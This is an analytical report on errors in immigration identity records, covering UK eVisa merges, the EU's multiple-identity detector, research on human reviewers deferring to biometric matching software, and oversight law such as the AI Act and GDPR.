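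An eVisa can also become incorrect after its holder has checked it. The Home Office keeps no fixed copy of a person's status. Software assembles the status from dozens of databases each time somebody needs it, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors*. Narita, writing for the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association, describes a woman called Tatiana whose record had previously been correct. When she came to prove her right to work, it had merged with her husband's, and she lost the job.

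In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Dan Hobbs, the senior Home Office official for migration and borders, told MPs in March 2026 that staff had fixed an early fault that put wrong photographs on eVisas and that he knew of no recent cases. Two weeks later the migration minister, Mike Tapp, wrote to the same MPs that a small share of records might still be mixed, mostly because of human error or biometric similarity, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Migration & Citizenship* (2026). Biometric similarity would explain a case that the3million passed to Parliament, in which a twin received her sister's name and suspected that software had compared their photographs.

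Nineteen civil society groups asked the ICO in November 2025 to investigate eVisas, but by May 2026 it had not committed to doing so. In July, a coalition of 20 groups and experts raised the complaint with MPs in Open Rights Group's *Data Security Inquiry and eVisa* (2026).

### The EU's multiple-identity detector

Under Regulations (EU) 2019/817 and 2019/818, the European Union is building a multiple-identity detector, a tool that will link people's records across its databases. Whenever an authority creates or updates a record in one database, the detector will search the others. It will compare biometrics where both databases hold them, and otherwise names, birth dates and travel documents. A match will produce a coloured link.

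| Link | Meaning | Who creates it |
|---|---|---|
| White | One person, with the same or similar details, or with a difference that an official has accepted | Software or an official |
| Yellow | The data conflict and nobody has checked them yet | Software |
| Green | Two different people who share some details | An official |
| Red | Somebody is using several identities, or another person's, without justification | An official |

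The authority that created or updated the record has to resolve a yellow link. That may be a border guard, a consulate or an asylum office. If the link involves certain SIS alerts, such as one for a wanted or missing person, the national office that handles SIS enquiries resolves it instead. At a border, the official should hear the traveller's explanation and resolve the link within 12 hours where possible. The law also forbids any legal consequence based on a red link alone.

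The detector could help honest people with common names. A traveller who shares a name and birth date with someone under an entry ban now faces the same questions at every crossing. With a green link, the next guard would see that a colleague has already told the two apart.

The hard choice is between a white link and a red one. If an Afghan's fingerprints match in VIS and Eurodac but the birth dates differ by thirteen months, an official has to decide whether the difference is justified. One who reasons as the Swedish officials did will choose red. FRA said in 2018 that linked databases could help officials spot mistakes, but could also lead them to suspect people of deliberately giving false details.

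Software can create white links without any human check when the biometrics match and the details are similar. Nearly all of these links will be right. But a false face match tends to pair people of the same sex and origin, who are also more likely than random strangers to have similar names, so some of the worst errors could be given white links without anyone checking them.

The detector was still in development in June 2026. Once eu-LISA has finished testing it, a central EU unit will have a year to work through the links between existing records, though the European Commission can extend that period. Routine use is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

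### Catching errors before they spread

The simplest check is to have the person confirm the data before the official saves them. Practice varied among the countries FRA studied. Asylum applicants in Finland signed a form with their personal data. Migrants in Poland wrote their names on a questionnaire, and officials then converted the names into Latin letters. German police showed people obvious spelling errors and asked about them.

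A signature from an applicant who cannot read the form is weak evidence that the details are correct, so an interpreter should read every field aloud. The applicant should also write their name in their own script, so that a later official can see which name the Latin spelling represents. The record should keep the birth date in the calendar the applicant used and mark any part that is an estimate. Scanning one finger again and comparing it with the record just saved would have exposed the Belgian swap while both applicants were still in the building.

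Reading the data back won't stop a person who wants to deceive, and FRA noted that someone with an SIS alert against them has a reason to lie. Even then, it helps the authorities, because an applicant who has confirmed a birth date through an interpreter cannot easily claim later that a clerk got it wrong.

Linking records requires evidence from independent sources. A matching score counts surname, birth date and birthplace as three agreements, but within a family they are worth little more than one. Fingerprints together with a passport number read from the chip are much stronger evidence, because a relative would have to share both to be linked by mistake. A typed passport number is weaker, as the family applications under one document number showed.

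Several MPs at the March 2026 hearing wanted the government to give each person one number for everything. Hobbs replied that people born abroad may become British later in life, so no existing number may work for everyone at every stage. A new number would reduce the guessing, but an official would still have to attach it to the right person, and FRA's interviewees had seen fingerprints recorded under the wrong file number in Eurodac.

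Government guidance for the Verify service, *Decide your matching strategy*, advises each service to decide in advance what to do when several records could match. For immigration records, the safer rule is to keep possible matches separate until a trained person has checked them. Some people will have two incomplete records in the meantime, but staff can join two records later far more easily than they can split a merged one.

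How easily staff can separate wrongly linked records depends on how the database stores the link. If the original records stay intact and the link is a separate entry, with its date, author and evidence, staff can undo a mistake by deleting that entry. The EU's detector will store its links this way. Home Office staff have had to work out by hand which details belong to whom, and repairs to one part of the system have damaged others. In March 2025 a patch for an unrelated bug locked many people out of their eVisa accounts or showed them incorrect information, according to Open Rights Group's *ICO Evisa Inquiry* (2025). Deleting a wrong link does not reopen a refusal that an official has already based on it, so a database should also log who viewed a linked record and when.

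## Why human reviewers accept wrong matches

Governments usually have a person check the software's results to guard against false matches. Officials will have to decide whether a conflict flagged by the EU's multiple-identity detector has an innocent explanation, and operators at automated border gates can override the machine, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (2018). To catch a false match, a reviewer has to see that the two samples come from different people and then overrule a system that is nearly always right. Psychologists have tested both abilities, mostly with faces, and found reasons to worry about each.

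### Comparing two unfamiliar faces

People easily recognise friends in old photographs, which may lead them to overestimate how well they can compare strangers' faces. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of this skill at the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day. Thirty officers sat at their desks while 34 students approached one at a time with numbered cards. When an officer typed in a student's number, a laptop showed a photograph for ten seconds, either of that student or of a similar-looking student of the same sex. The students didn't know which photograph was shown, so their behaviour couldn't reveal the answer.

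The officers rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones, under easier conditions than a border guard faces. The genuine photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each "impostor" from a pool of 17 people, whereas a real impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles them. In a later test with older photographs, 27 officers and 38 students correctly judged only 71% of the pairs that showed the same person and 89% of the pairs that showed different people.

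The officers had spent more than eight years in the job on average, but experience made no measurable difference to their accuracy. They scored 79% on a standard face-matching test, against 81% for the general public. White and colleagues suspect that officers can't learn from their mistakes because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. Some officers made no errors, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%.

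German passport officers did better than novices in a study by Wirth and Carbon, although officers who had been in the job longer did worse than newer ones. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites the officers' advantage over novices as a contrast to the Sydney results.

### Choosing from a candidate list

Reviewing search results is harder than checking one passport, because the software has already picked the people who look most like the person in the photograph. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used photographs from real Australian passport applications to search a database of more than a million. Participants saw each applicant above eight similar faces the software had selected. In half of the lists, the researchers had replaced one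 of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the right face or decide that it wasn't there.

| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review such lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Passport officers who used the software checked about 60 lists a day on average, yet did no better than people who had never seen one. The specialists did better because they chose fewer wrong faces, but when the applicant was in the list, they missed the right face about as often as everyone else. The study included only seven specialists, so it can't show whether their advantage came from training, feedback from colleagues or natural talent.

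An earlier experiment with students suggests that children's photographs are even harder to match. Accuracy was 39% for children aged 6 to 13 and 45% for applicants in their forties, even though the children's photographs were taken about six years apart and the adults' almost ten. Officials who compare photographs of young children in Eurodac will face the same difficulty.

Half of the test lists contained the applicant, but very few do in real fraud screening, so these scores don't measure a passport office's error rate.

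The order of a candidate list can also influence the reviewer. For *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2012), Dror and Wertheim gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 lists of 15 prints each as part of their normal casework, and varied the position of the matching print. According to the summary in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), the examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. This habit was reasonable, since most true matches in ordinary casework come at the top, but it meant that the examiners were partly relying on the software's ranking when they were supposed to be checking its results.

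In an experiment on face searches, Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 lay people to compare a robbery suspect's face with those of three candidates, none of whom was the suspect. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the top score as the most similar to the suspect, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 and 3.2 for the others. But the scores had no effect on whom they finally picked, and each of the three candidates received about a third of the choices.

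In a second task, biographical details replaced the scores. The candidate with convictions for similar crimes received 51% of the choices, compared with 26% for one who had been in prison at the time of the robbery and 23% for one who had served in the coast guard. The difference between the tasks is weak evidence that a criminal record misleads people more than a score does, because all the faces were white in the first task and black in the second, and most participants failed an attention check. Still, immigration reviewers could be misled in a similar way by a note in the file about an earlier refusal or a suspected false name.

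A colleague's opinion can have a similar effect. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), participants leaned towards the decision of an invented expert who had supposedly already examined the faces. Participants with a talent for recognising faces were no less affected.

### How a reported match shifts judgement

Many reviewers see a single match that they have to confirm, rather than a list. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied this situation with 376 volunteers in Maryland, who each judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw every pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another human. The researchers swapped the labels between two versions of the survey, so the labels were unrelated to the correct answers.

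| Label on the pair | Different people judged to be the same | Same person recognised |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates two possible reasons for such a result. People may have become worse at telling the pairs apart, which would lower their sensitivity. Or they may have changed their criterion, meaning how alike two faces must look before they accept a match. If H is the share of same-person pairs that people recognise, and F the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly accept, then:

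sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity was 1.38 with the label "different people" and 1.24 with "same person", a difference small enough to be due to chance. The criterion fell from 0.27 to 0.05, a change too large to attribute to chance. The volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well with either label, but the "same person" label lowered the resemblance they required to accept a match, much as an operator can lower the software's threshold.

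Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone than a computer's. The effect was moderate, as three quarters of the judgements on wrong "same person" labels still went against the label.

Lowering one's criterion for accepting a match isn't always a mistake. The hypothetical asylum office described earlier had 4,765 matches, of which 15 were false. A reviewer who judged every pair with the skill of the Sydney passport officers, ignoring the system's result, would catch about 13 of the false matches but also reject 285 correct ones, so about 96% of the rejections would be wrong. That reviewer would make about 287 mistakes in total, compared with 15 for someone who approved every match without looking.

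A reviewer who approves every match provides no check on the software, though. The file will show a match by the software and a confirmation by an official, which looks like two pieces of evidence when there is only one. Reviewers' objections are too unreliable to settle a case, but they could help decide which matches an expert should examine.

Even 13 out of 15 is optimistic for face matches, because people tend to have trouble with the same pairs of faces as the software. Carragher and Hancock found this in experiments that Mueller and colleagues cite.

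### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Reviewers also overrule systems that are right. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 lay people judge 78 pairs of faces. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final one. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 65% to 79%, but copying every answer would have raised it to 92.3%.

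On the six pairs that the system got wrong, participants gave 31% to 45% fewer correct final answers than first answers, depending on how long they had seen the faces. They changed correct answers to match the system's wrong ones, though they also rejected its correct advice on other pairs.

Mueller and colleagues used a system that made no mistakes on the 160 pairs in their test. They told the 110 participants, who all lived in London, that it had previously been more than 99.9% accurate. Participants became more accurate, but none got every pair right. Among the 56 whom the researchers asked, how much people said they trusted AI did not predict how well they used its advice.

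*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, which supports relying on good systems. But when the humans were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. A reviewer is therefore most likely to add something if they can judge the evidence better than the software can, which few asylum officials can do with fingerprints.

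Some groups are less inclined to follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

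In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These figures understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to the public.

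Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public, and they knew more about AI. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That probably overstates their resistance, because the count for the cadets seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The count covers 516 rounds, about the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%).

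In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that studies of experts also disagree on whether automation bias occurs when a system suggests one answer and the expert accepts or rejects it. They also note that experts depend less on a system's explanations when they can reach a decision from the raw data. A fingerprint examiner can compare the two sets of prints, but a caseworker who sees only the word "hit" has no raw data to check.

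### What makes reviewers give way

One suspected cause is that the system's answer draws reviewers' attention away from the faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) suggested this in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, after showing people pairs of faces with labels from a fictitious system that was right 60% of the time, wrong 20% and undecided 20%. Wrong labels made people less accurate even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. The results of Howard and colleagues count against this explanation, because distracted volunteers should have become worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. But those volunteers judged only 12 pairs with no time limit, and an officer with a queue of travellers may look less carefully.

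There is stronger evidence that people rely more on the algorithm when a comparison is difficult. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) made the comparison harder by covering part of the face, and the algorithm's decision then had more influence on people's judgements. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants switched to the system's wrong answer in 33% of cases when they had only guessed at first, compared with 7% when they had felt certain. Reviewers are therefore most likely to adopt the system's answer on difficult matches, where a second opinion would be most useful.

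Time pressure has a less certain effect. Participants in the same experiment changed their minds more often after seeing the faces for two seconds than after seeing them for ten. They didn't accept significantly more of the system's errors at the shorter time, but there were only two errors at each speed, too few for a good test. Fysh and Bindemann cite earlier work in which people without machine aid grew worse over a long session at spotting when two faces belonged to different people. *Face matching in a long task* (2015) reports that enforced breaks and a change of desk did not prevent the decline.

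More effort doesn't guarantee a better check either. When Recchia and colleagues let people research an AI model's answers online, the participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who expects an answer to be right can easily find support for it. An official who searches a file for confirmation of a match could find support for a wrong match in the same way.

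Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger that Mueller and colleagues describe, people missed about a quarter of the mismatched pairs of faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when only one pair in ten was. The experiment involved no machine, so it did not show automation bias, but automation can also make errors rare. A review of earlier research by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people over-relied more on consistently accurate systems than on systems whose accuracy varied. As software improves, reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes.

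Mueller and colleagues found that the way the system presents its answer can make this worse. Only a tenth of their pairs were mismatches. Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" soon became more inclined to answer "match", and the system's answer changed their confidence as much on doubtful pairs as on clear ones. Participants who saw a similarity score were more careful when it was close to the threshold. However, the researchers had rescaled and explained the score, which made it more helpful than a supplier's raw number. The two groups also took part in separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain some of the result.

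These experiments provide less evidence about blame than about the other causes. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people condemn a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. To an official, confirming a match may feel like letting the procedure run its course, while overriding it is a personal decision. If the applicant later turns out to have lied, colleagues will ask who let the case through. Fear of blame is therefore a plausible reason to accept a match, but participants in the face experiments had nothing comparable at stake. It could also make officials more willing to override matches in an office that had recently lost a case over a wrongful detention.

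### Officials and stereotypes

Reviewers may defer to a machine more readily about some people than about others. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) describe this as selective adherence, in which officials follow advice more readily when it agrees with a stereotype about the person's group. They distinguish it from automation bias, which would not depend on who the person was.

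In three experiments in the Netherlands, people did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second, with 904 participants, people followed advice more often when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory risk algorithm.

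Howard and colleagues also found no difference between human and machine advice for faces. This is only partly reassuring, because officials who defer to software no more than to colleagues still let false matches through.

Selective adherence would be hard to spot in an immigration office because a reviewer's overall acceptance rate could look normal. The reviewer might accept a match at once for an applicant whose nationality they associate with false identities, but ask for a second look when the applicant seems respectable.

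The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. Such bias is hard to detect partly because each biased recommendation can look reasonable, and the pattern appears only across many cases. By contrast, a single comparison with better evidence can expose a false match.

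Information about a system's possible bias may help a little. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people to grant or refuse parole using profiles in which the researchers had spread the same criminal histories evenly across ethnic groups and sexes. Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias when they had AI advice and a chart of the system's possible ethnic bias than when they decided alone. But the researchers had also balanced the advice, and the chart made only a marginal further difference.

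### From the laboratory to the immigration office

The use of lay participants is a limited weakness, since many real users have no training either. A US government audit that Stewart and Kukucka cite found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Real officials, however, know more about each case than the participants did. They may have interviewed the applicant and seen documents. This information can expose a false match, but it can also make one look more convincing, as the convictions did in the face-search experiment.

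The experiments also contained far more wrong answers than asylum officials see. Half of Howard and colleagues' labels were wrong, and Hua and colleagues' simulated system was wrong on one pair in 13. At Eurodac's rate of about one detected false match in 3,000, an official who handled ten matches a day would see one about every 300 working days. If rarity makes reviewers less alert, that official may be worse at noticing a false match than the participants were, but no experiment has measured by how much.

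The biggest gap in this research is fingerprints, which asylum offices mainly rely on. Nearly all of the studies concern faces. Most asylum officials can't compare fingerprints, so they form no impression of their own that the system's answer could sway. They either trust the match or look for a reason outside the prints to doubt it. None of the research tested voices either, which human listeners compared in the British cases about alleged cheating in English tests.

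The photograph in the matching Eurodac record can give a reviewer a reason to doubt a fingerprint match. Two strangers with similar fingerprints are no more likely than other strangers to have similar faces, so even an untrained official should notice many false fingerprint matches. The photograph will be much less useful for checking the results of face searches, where false matches tend to look plausible.

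## Setting up a human review that can overturn a match

An asylum official who sees only the word "hit" cannot check a fingerprint match, so someone with training has to do it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013), which governed the Eurodac database until June 2026, required a trained fingerprint expert in the receiving country to check every match immediately. The 2024 regulation requires that check only "where necessary".

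The change saves work on matches that are nearly all correct. But an expert now gets involved only if somebody notices a reason to doubt the match, and the record often contains little that could raise doubt. Records from before June 2026 contain no photograph, name or birth date. If one of them falsely matches an applicant of the same sex, the official can only check its dates and places against the applicant's account. The applicant will deny the match, but some applicants also deny correct matches.

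Face matches will be checked more strictly. Once Eurodac has face recognition software, a country may search by face alone if it cannot take someone's fingerprints because the fingertips are damaged or missing, but an expert must verify any match. If the fingerprints and the face both match, checking the face result is optional under the European Union regulation.

### What other laws add

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Governments can pass laws that allow such decisions, but those laws must contain safeguards, and the conditions are stricter for decisions that use biometric data.

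In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to argue that an official's signature takes a decision outside this rule. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had calculated how likely a person was to repay a loan. A lender had then turned the person down. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

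The same reasoning could cover an official who follows every fingerprint match and cannot check any of them. The comparison is imperfect, because a poor credit score led almost automatically to a refusal, while a Eurodac match is one piece of evidence about which country is responsible for a claim, and family ties can outweigh it.

The UK rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act permits more automated decisions than the old law, if people can learn of them, contest them and obtain human intervention, but it keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as biometrics. It says little about what "meaningful" means. In *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, the data protection regulator (the ICO) had read the earlier law as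 requiring human input to be active and to have "a meaningful influence on the outcomes". A low rejection rate doesn't show whether a review meets that standard, because a careful reviewer of Eurodac matches would also confirm nearly all of them.

The EU's AI Act has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely, without their active involvement. An authority may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule probably does not cover an applicant who puts her fingers on a scanner, because she takes an active part, and it is better suited to cameras that scan a crowd. For all high-risk systems, including those that identify people in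 migration and asylum cases, the Act requires that human overseers be able to override the output, stop the system and stay alert to automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. The new date for systems of this kind is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU's own large databases may have longer, because the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gave AI components of Eurodac and similar systems until the end of 2030 if they were in use before August 2027.

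In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people. It gave US federal agencies a year to introduce testing, operator training and human oversight for these systems, and to offer people a timely human review where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

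### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies require. Second, requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. When the tool then makes a mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who should have caught it.

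Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then get to review and approve the plan.

The argument that human review gives false reassurance matters most when the tool is inaccurate. Eurodac's fingerprint search is accurate enough to be worth using even if the expert's check added nothing. A face search as unreliable as one that NIST tested on East Asian women would not be, but a promise that a person checks every result could still persuade a government to buy it.

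Some evidence suggests that people can catch a tool's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had given some families the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the tool in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. However, they had other information about the family, whereas an asylum official shown only a "hit" has nothing else to judge it by.

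Eurodac's figures also count against the strongest version of Green's claim. Someone detected the false matches that countries reported in 2024, when the law still required an expert to check every result, though nobody knows how many others the experts missed.

Reviewers can therefore catch errors if they have the time, information and authority. Green doubts that they usually do. He told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). If he is right, more staff and better procedures could solve part of the problem. His demand for evidence still makes sense, because an agency can easily claim that its reviewers have enough time.

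### How the IPIC tool favours acceptance

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to choose which cases its enforcement staff should work on next. The tool applies written rules to immigration records and does not compare biometrics. It recommends an action to consider and lists the results in order of priority. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

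Officials have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, according to Privacy International, a campaign group that examined the training materials. Suppose an official needs three minutes to consider a recommendation and two more to write a reason. Accepting all 100 recommendations in a batch would take 300 minutes, and rejecting 20 of them would take the total to 340. The difference is small, but an official in a hurry will notice the extra two minutes in every doubtful case.

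The effect on the file may matter more, because only a rejection records reasons that a supervisor can later criticise. The official therefore has less to fear from accepting a match. If the case later goes wrong, nobody can tell from the file whether the official considered it carefully or simply clicked.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) sets out the Home Office's defence that a person reviews every recommendation that leads to a decision affecting a migrant, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that the user guides encourage staff to reject unsuitable ones. Staff who accept a recommendation still have to enter the action in the main casework system before it starts. There is also a sensible reason to ask staff to explain rejections, since the explanations can show managers which rules produce poor recommendations.

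The regulator accepted the Home Office's account, but it was deciding a freedom of information dispute over redacted documents and did not test whether staff review the recommendations properly. The Home Office checks a random sample of the data and rules each year, which could reveal a faulty rule but not necessarily an inattentive reviewer.

The two sides also disagree about what the tool affects. The Home Office said it does not use IPIC's rules to decide on applications, removal directions or bail, but Privacy International found references in the training materials to bail conditions, removals and cases under the post-Brexit residence scheme. Both could be right if IPIC recommends which bail cases an official should take up but not how to decide them. Even so, being selected can matter a great deal to someone the authorities would otherwise have left alone.

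In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, used to review the electronic tagging of migrants. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, so some decisions may legally count as fully automated. The group had reported no outcome by May 2026. Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026) still lists IPIC among the tools the Home Office is trying out or using, and calls it opaque.

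There is no evidence on how often staff reject a recommendation, or how often they should. So it is a plausible guess that staff accept more recommendations because they must give reasons only for rejecting them, but nobody has shown how many more.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Some remedies for over-reliance are easy to adopt. Howard and colleagues measured the influence of a "same person" label. An office could avoid that influence by having reviewers judge each pair before they see the software's result.

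A pair normally reaches a reviewer only because the software has matched it, so hiding the word "match" changes nothing if the reviewer can infer it. The office also has to mix in pairs of different people who look similar enough that the reviewer can't pick them out at a glance. Adding 1,000 such pairs a week to 10,000 software matches would take 50 extra hours, at three minutes a pair. Reviewers would also see mismatches more often, which should help them stay alert, and the office could use the added pairs to test the reviewers.

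Hua and colleagues found that people often abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the software, so the answer a reviewer gives before seeing the software's should stand. If the two answers differ, the case should go to an expert who has seen neither.

The order of work matters for fingerprints too, as a mistake by the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) shows. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spanish police shared with the FBI an image of a print from a bag of detonators. An FBI database search returned 20 candidates, one of them Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners declared that the print was Mayfield's, and the FBI held him for two weeks, until Spanish police identified an Algerian man as the source.

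The US Justice Department's inspector general found in 2006 that the examiners, after seeing Mayfield's clear print, began to find its features in the blurred one. An examiner can guard against this circular reasoning by marking the features of the questioned print before looking at the candidate's. Eurodac normally compares full sets of prints from living people, so examiners are much less likely to see features that aren't there, but when a scan is poor the precaution is worth the small effort.

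The case for hiding scores and rankings is more mixed. An office that uses candidate lists should shuffle them, because Dror and Wertheim found a preference for the first print listed. Shuffling will slow reviewers down, since they can no longer start with the most likely candidate. But seeing a score can make reviewers more careful about borderline matches, as it did in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues. An office could get that benefit without influencing the first reviewer if it hid the score and automatically sent borderline matches to an expert.

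### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only if the two people judge separately. The FBI examiners who checked the mistaken Mayfield identification knew what their colleague had concluded, and even an expert appointed by the court agreed with them. Working side by side may not help either. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), people monitored a simulated flight with automated aids that sometimes failed, and two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong advice.

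The Home Office has a two-stage check in its trial of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. According to PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025), a trained Immigration Enforcement officer judges whether an alert is accurate and then decides whether to send colleagues to approach the person. Those colleagues can still spot a mistake, but they know the officer has already confirmed the alert.

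The effect of a second reviewer also depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose that an office receives 10,000 matches a week, of which 30 are false, and that its reviewers are as accurate as the Sydney passport officers. Each reviewer would accept 14% of false matches and reject 6% of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Review rule | False matches confirmed, out of 30 | Correct matches rejected, out of 9,970 |
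|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 4 | 598 |
| Two reviewers, and either can reject | Fewer than 1 | 1,161 |
| Two reviewers, and both must reject | 8 | 36 |

The AI Act's two-person rule works like the rule in the second row, because both people have to confirm the identification. It protects a wrongly matched person best, but it also leads to many mistaken objections. The third rule confirms more false matches than a single reviewer would, although an office could describe it as a double check.

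The figures in the second row are too favourable, because people tend to struggle with the same pairs of faces. If a stranger looks enough like the applicant to fool one reviewer, the other will probably be fooled too. It may therefore be better for the second reviewer to examine different evidence, since a fingerprint expert and an official who compares the photographs are unlikely to make the same mistake.

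Under any of these rules, an objection should only send the match to an expert. With one reviewer, the expert would receive about 624 matches a week and find about 26 of them false.

Training may matter too, as the results of Australia's specialist examiners suggested. Under Home Office guidance, only two specially trained groups may run facial image searches: caseworkers in its Immigration Fingerprint Bureau and passport counter-fraud officers.

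### Reasons, files and the power to stop

An office that asks reviewers to give reasons for rejecting a match should also ask for reasons when they accept one. Otherwise it repeats the imbalance in IPIC. At 10,000 matches a week, an extra half-minute on each would take 83 hours, or the weekly working time of two or three reviewers.

Much of that effort would be wasted if reviewers pasted in the same sentence every time. They could use a short form to record which features agree, which differ and whether the photograph was available. To keep costs down, the office could require reviewers to complete the full form only for matches that an applicant disputes or that could lead to detention or removal, as long as the same rule applied whether they upheld or overturned the match.

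No experiment has tested this arrangement in an immigration office. The nearest evidence comes from another flight simulation, in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. That result supports making reviewers answerable for wrong acceptances as well as wrong rejections, but it does not show that a written form is enough.

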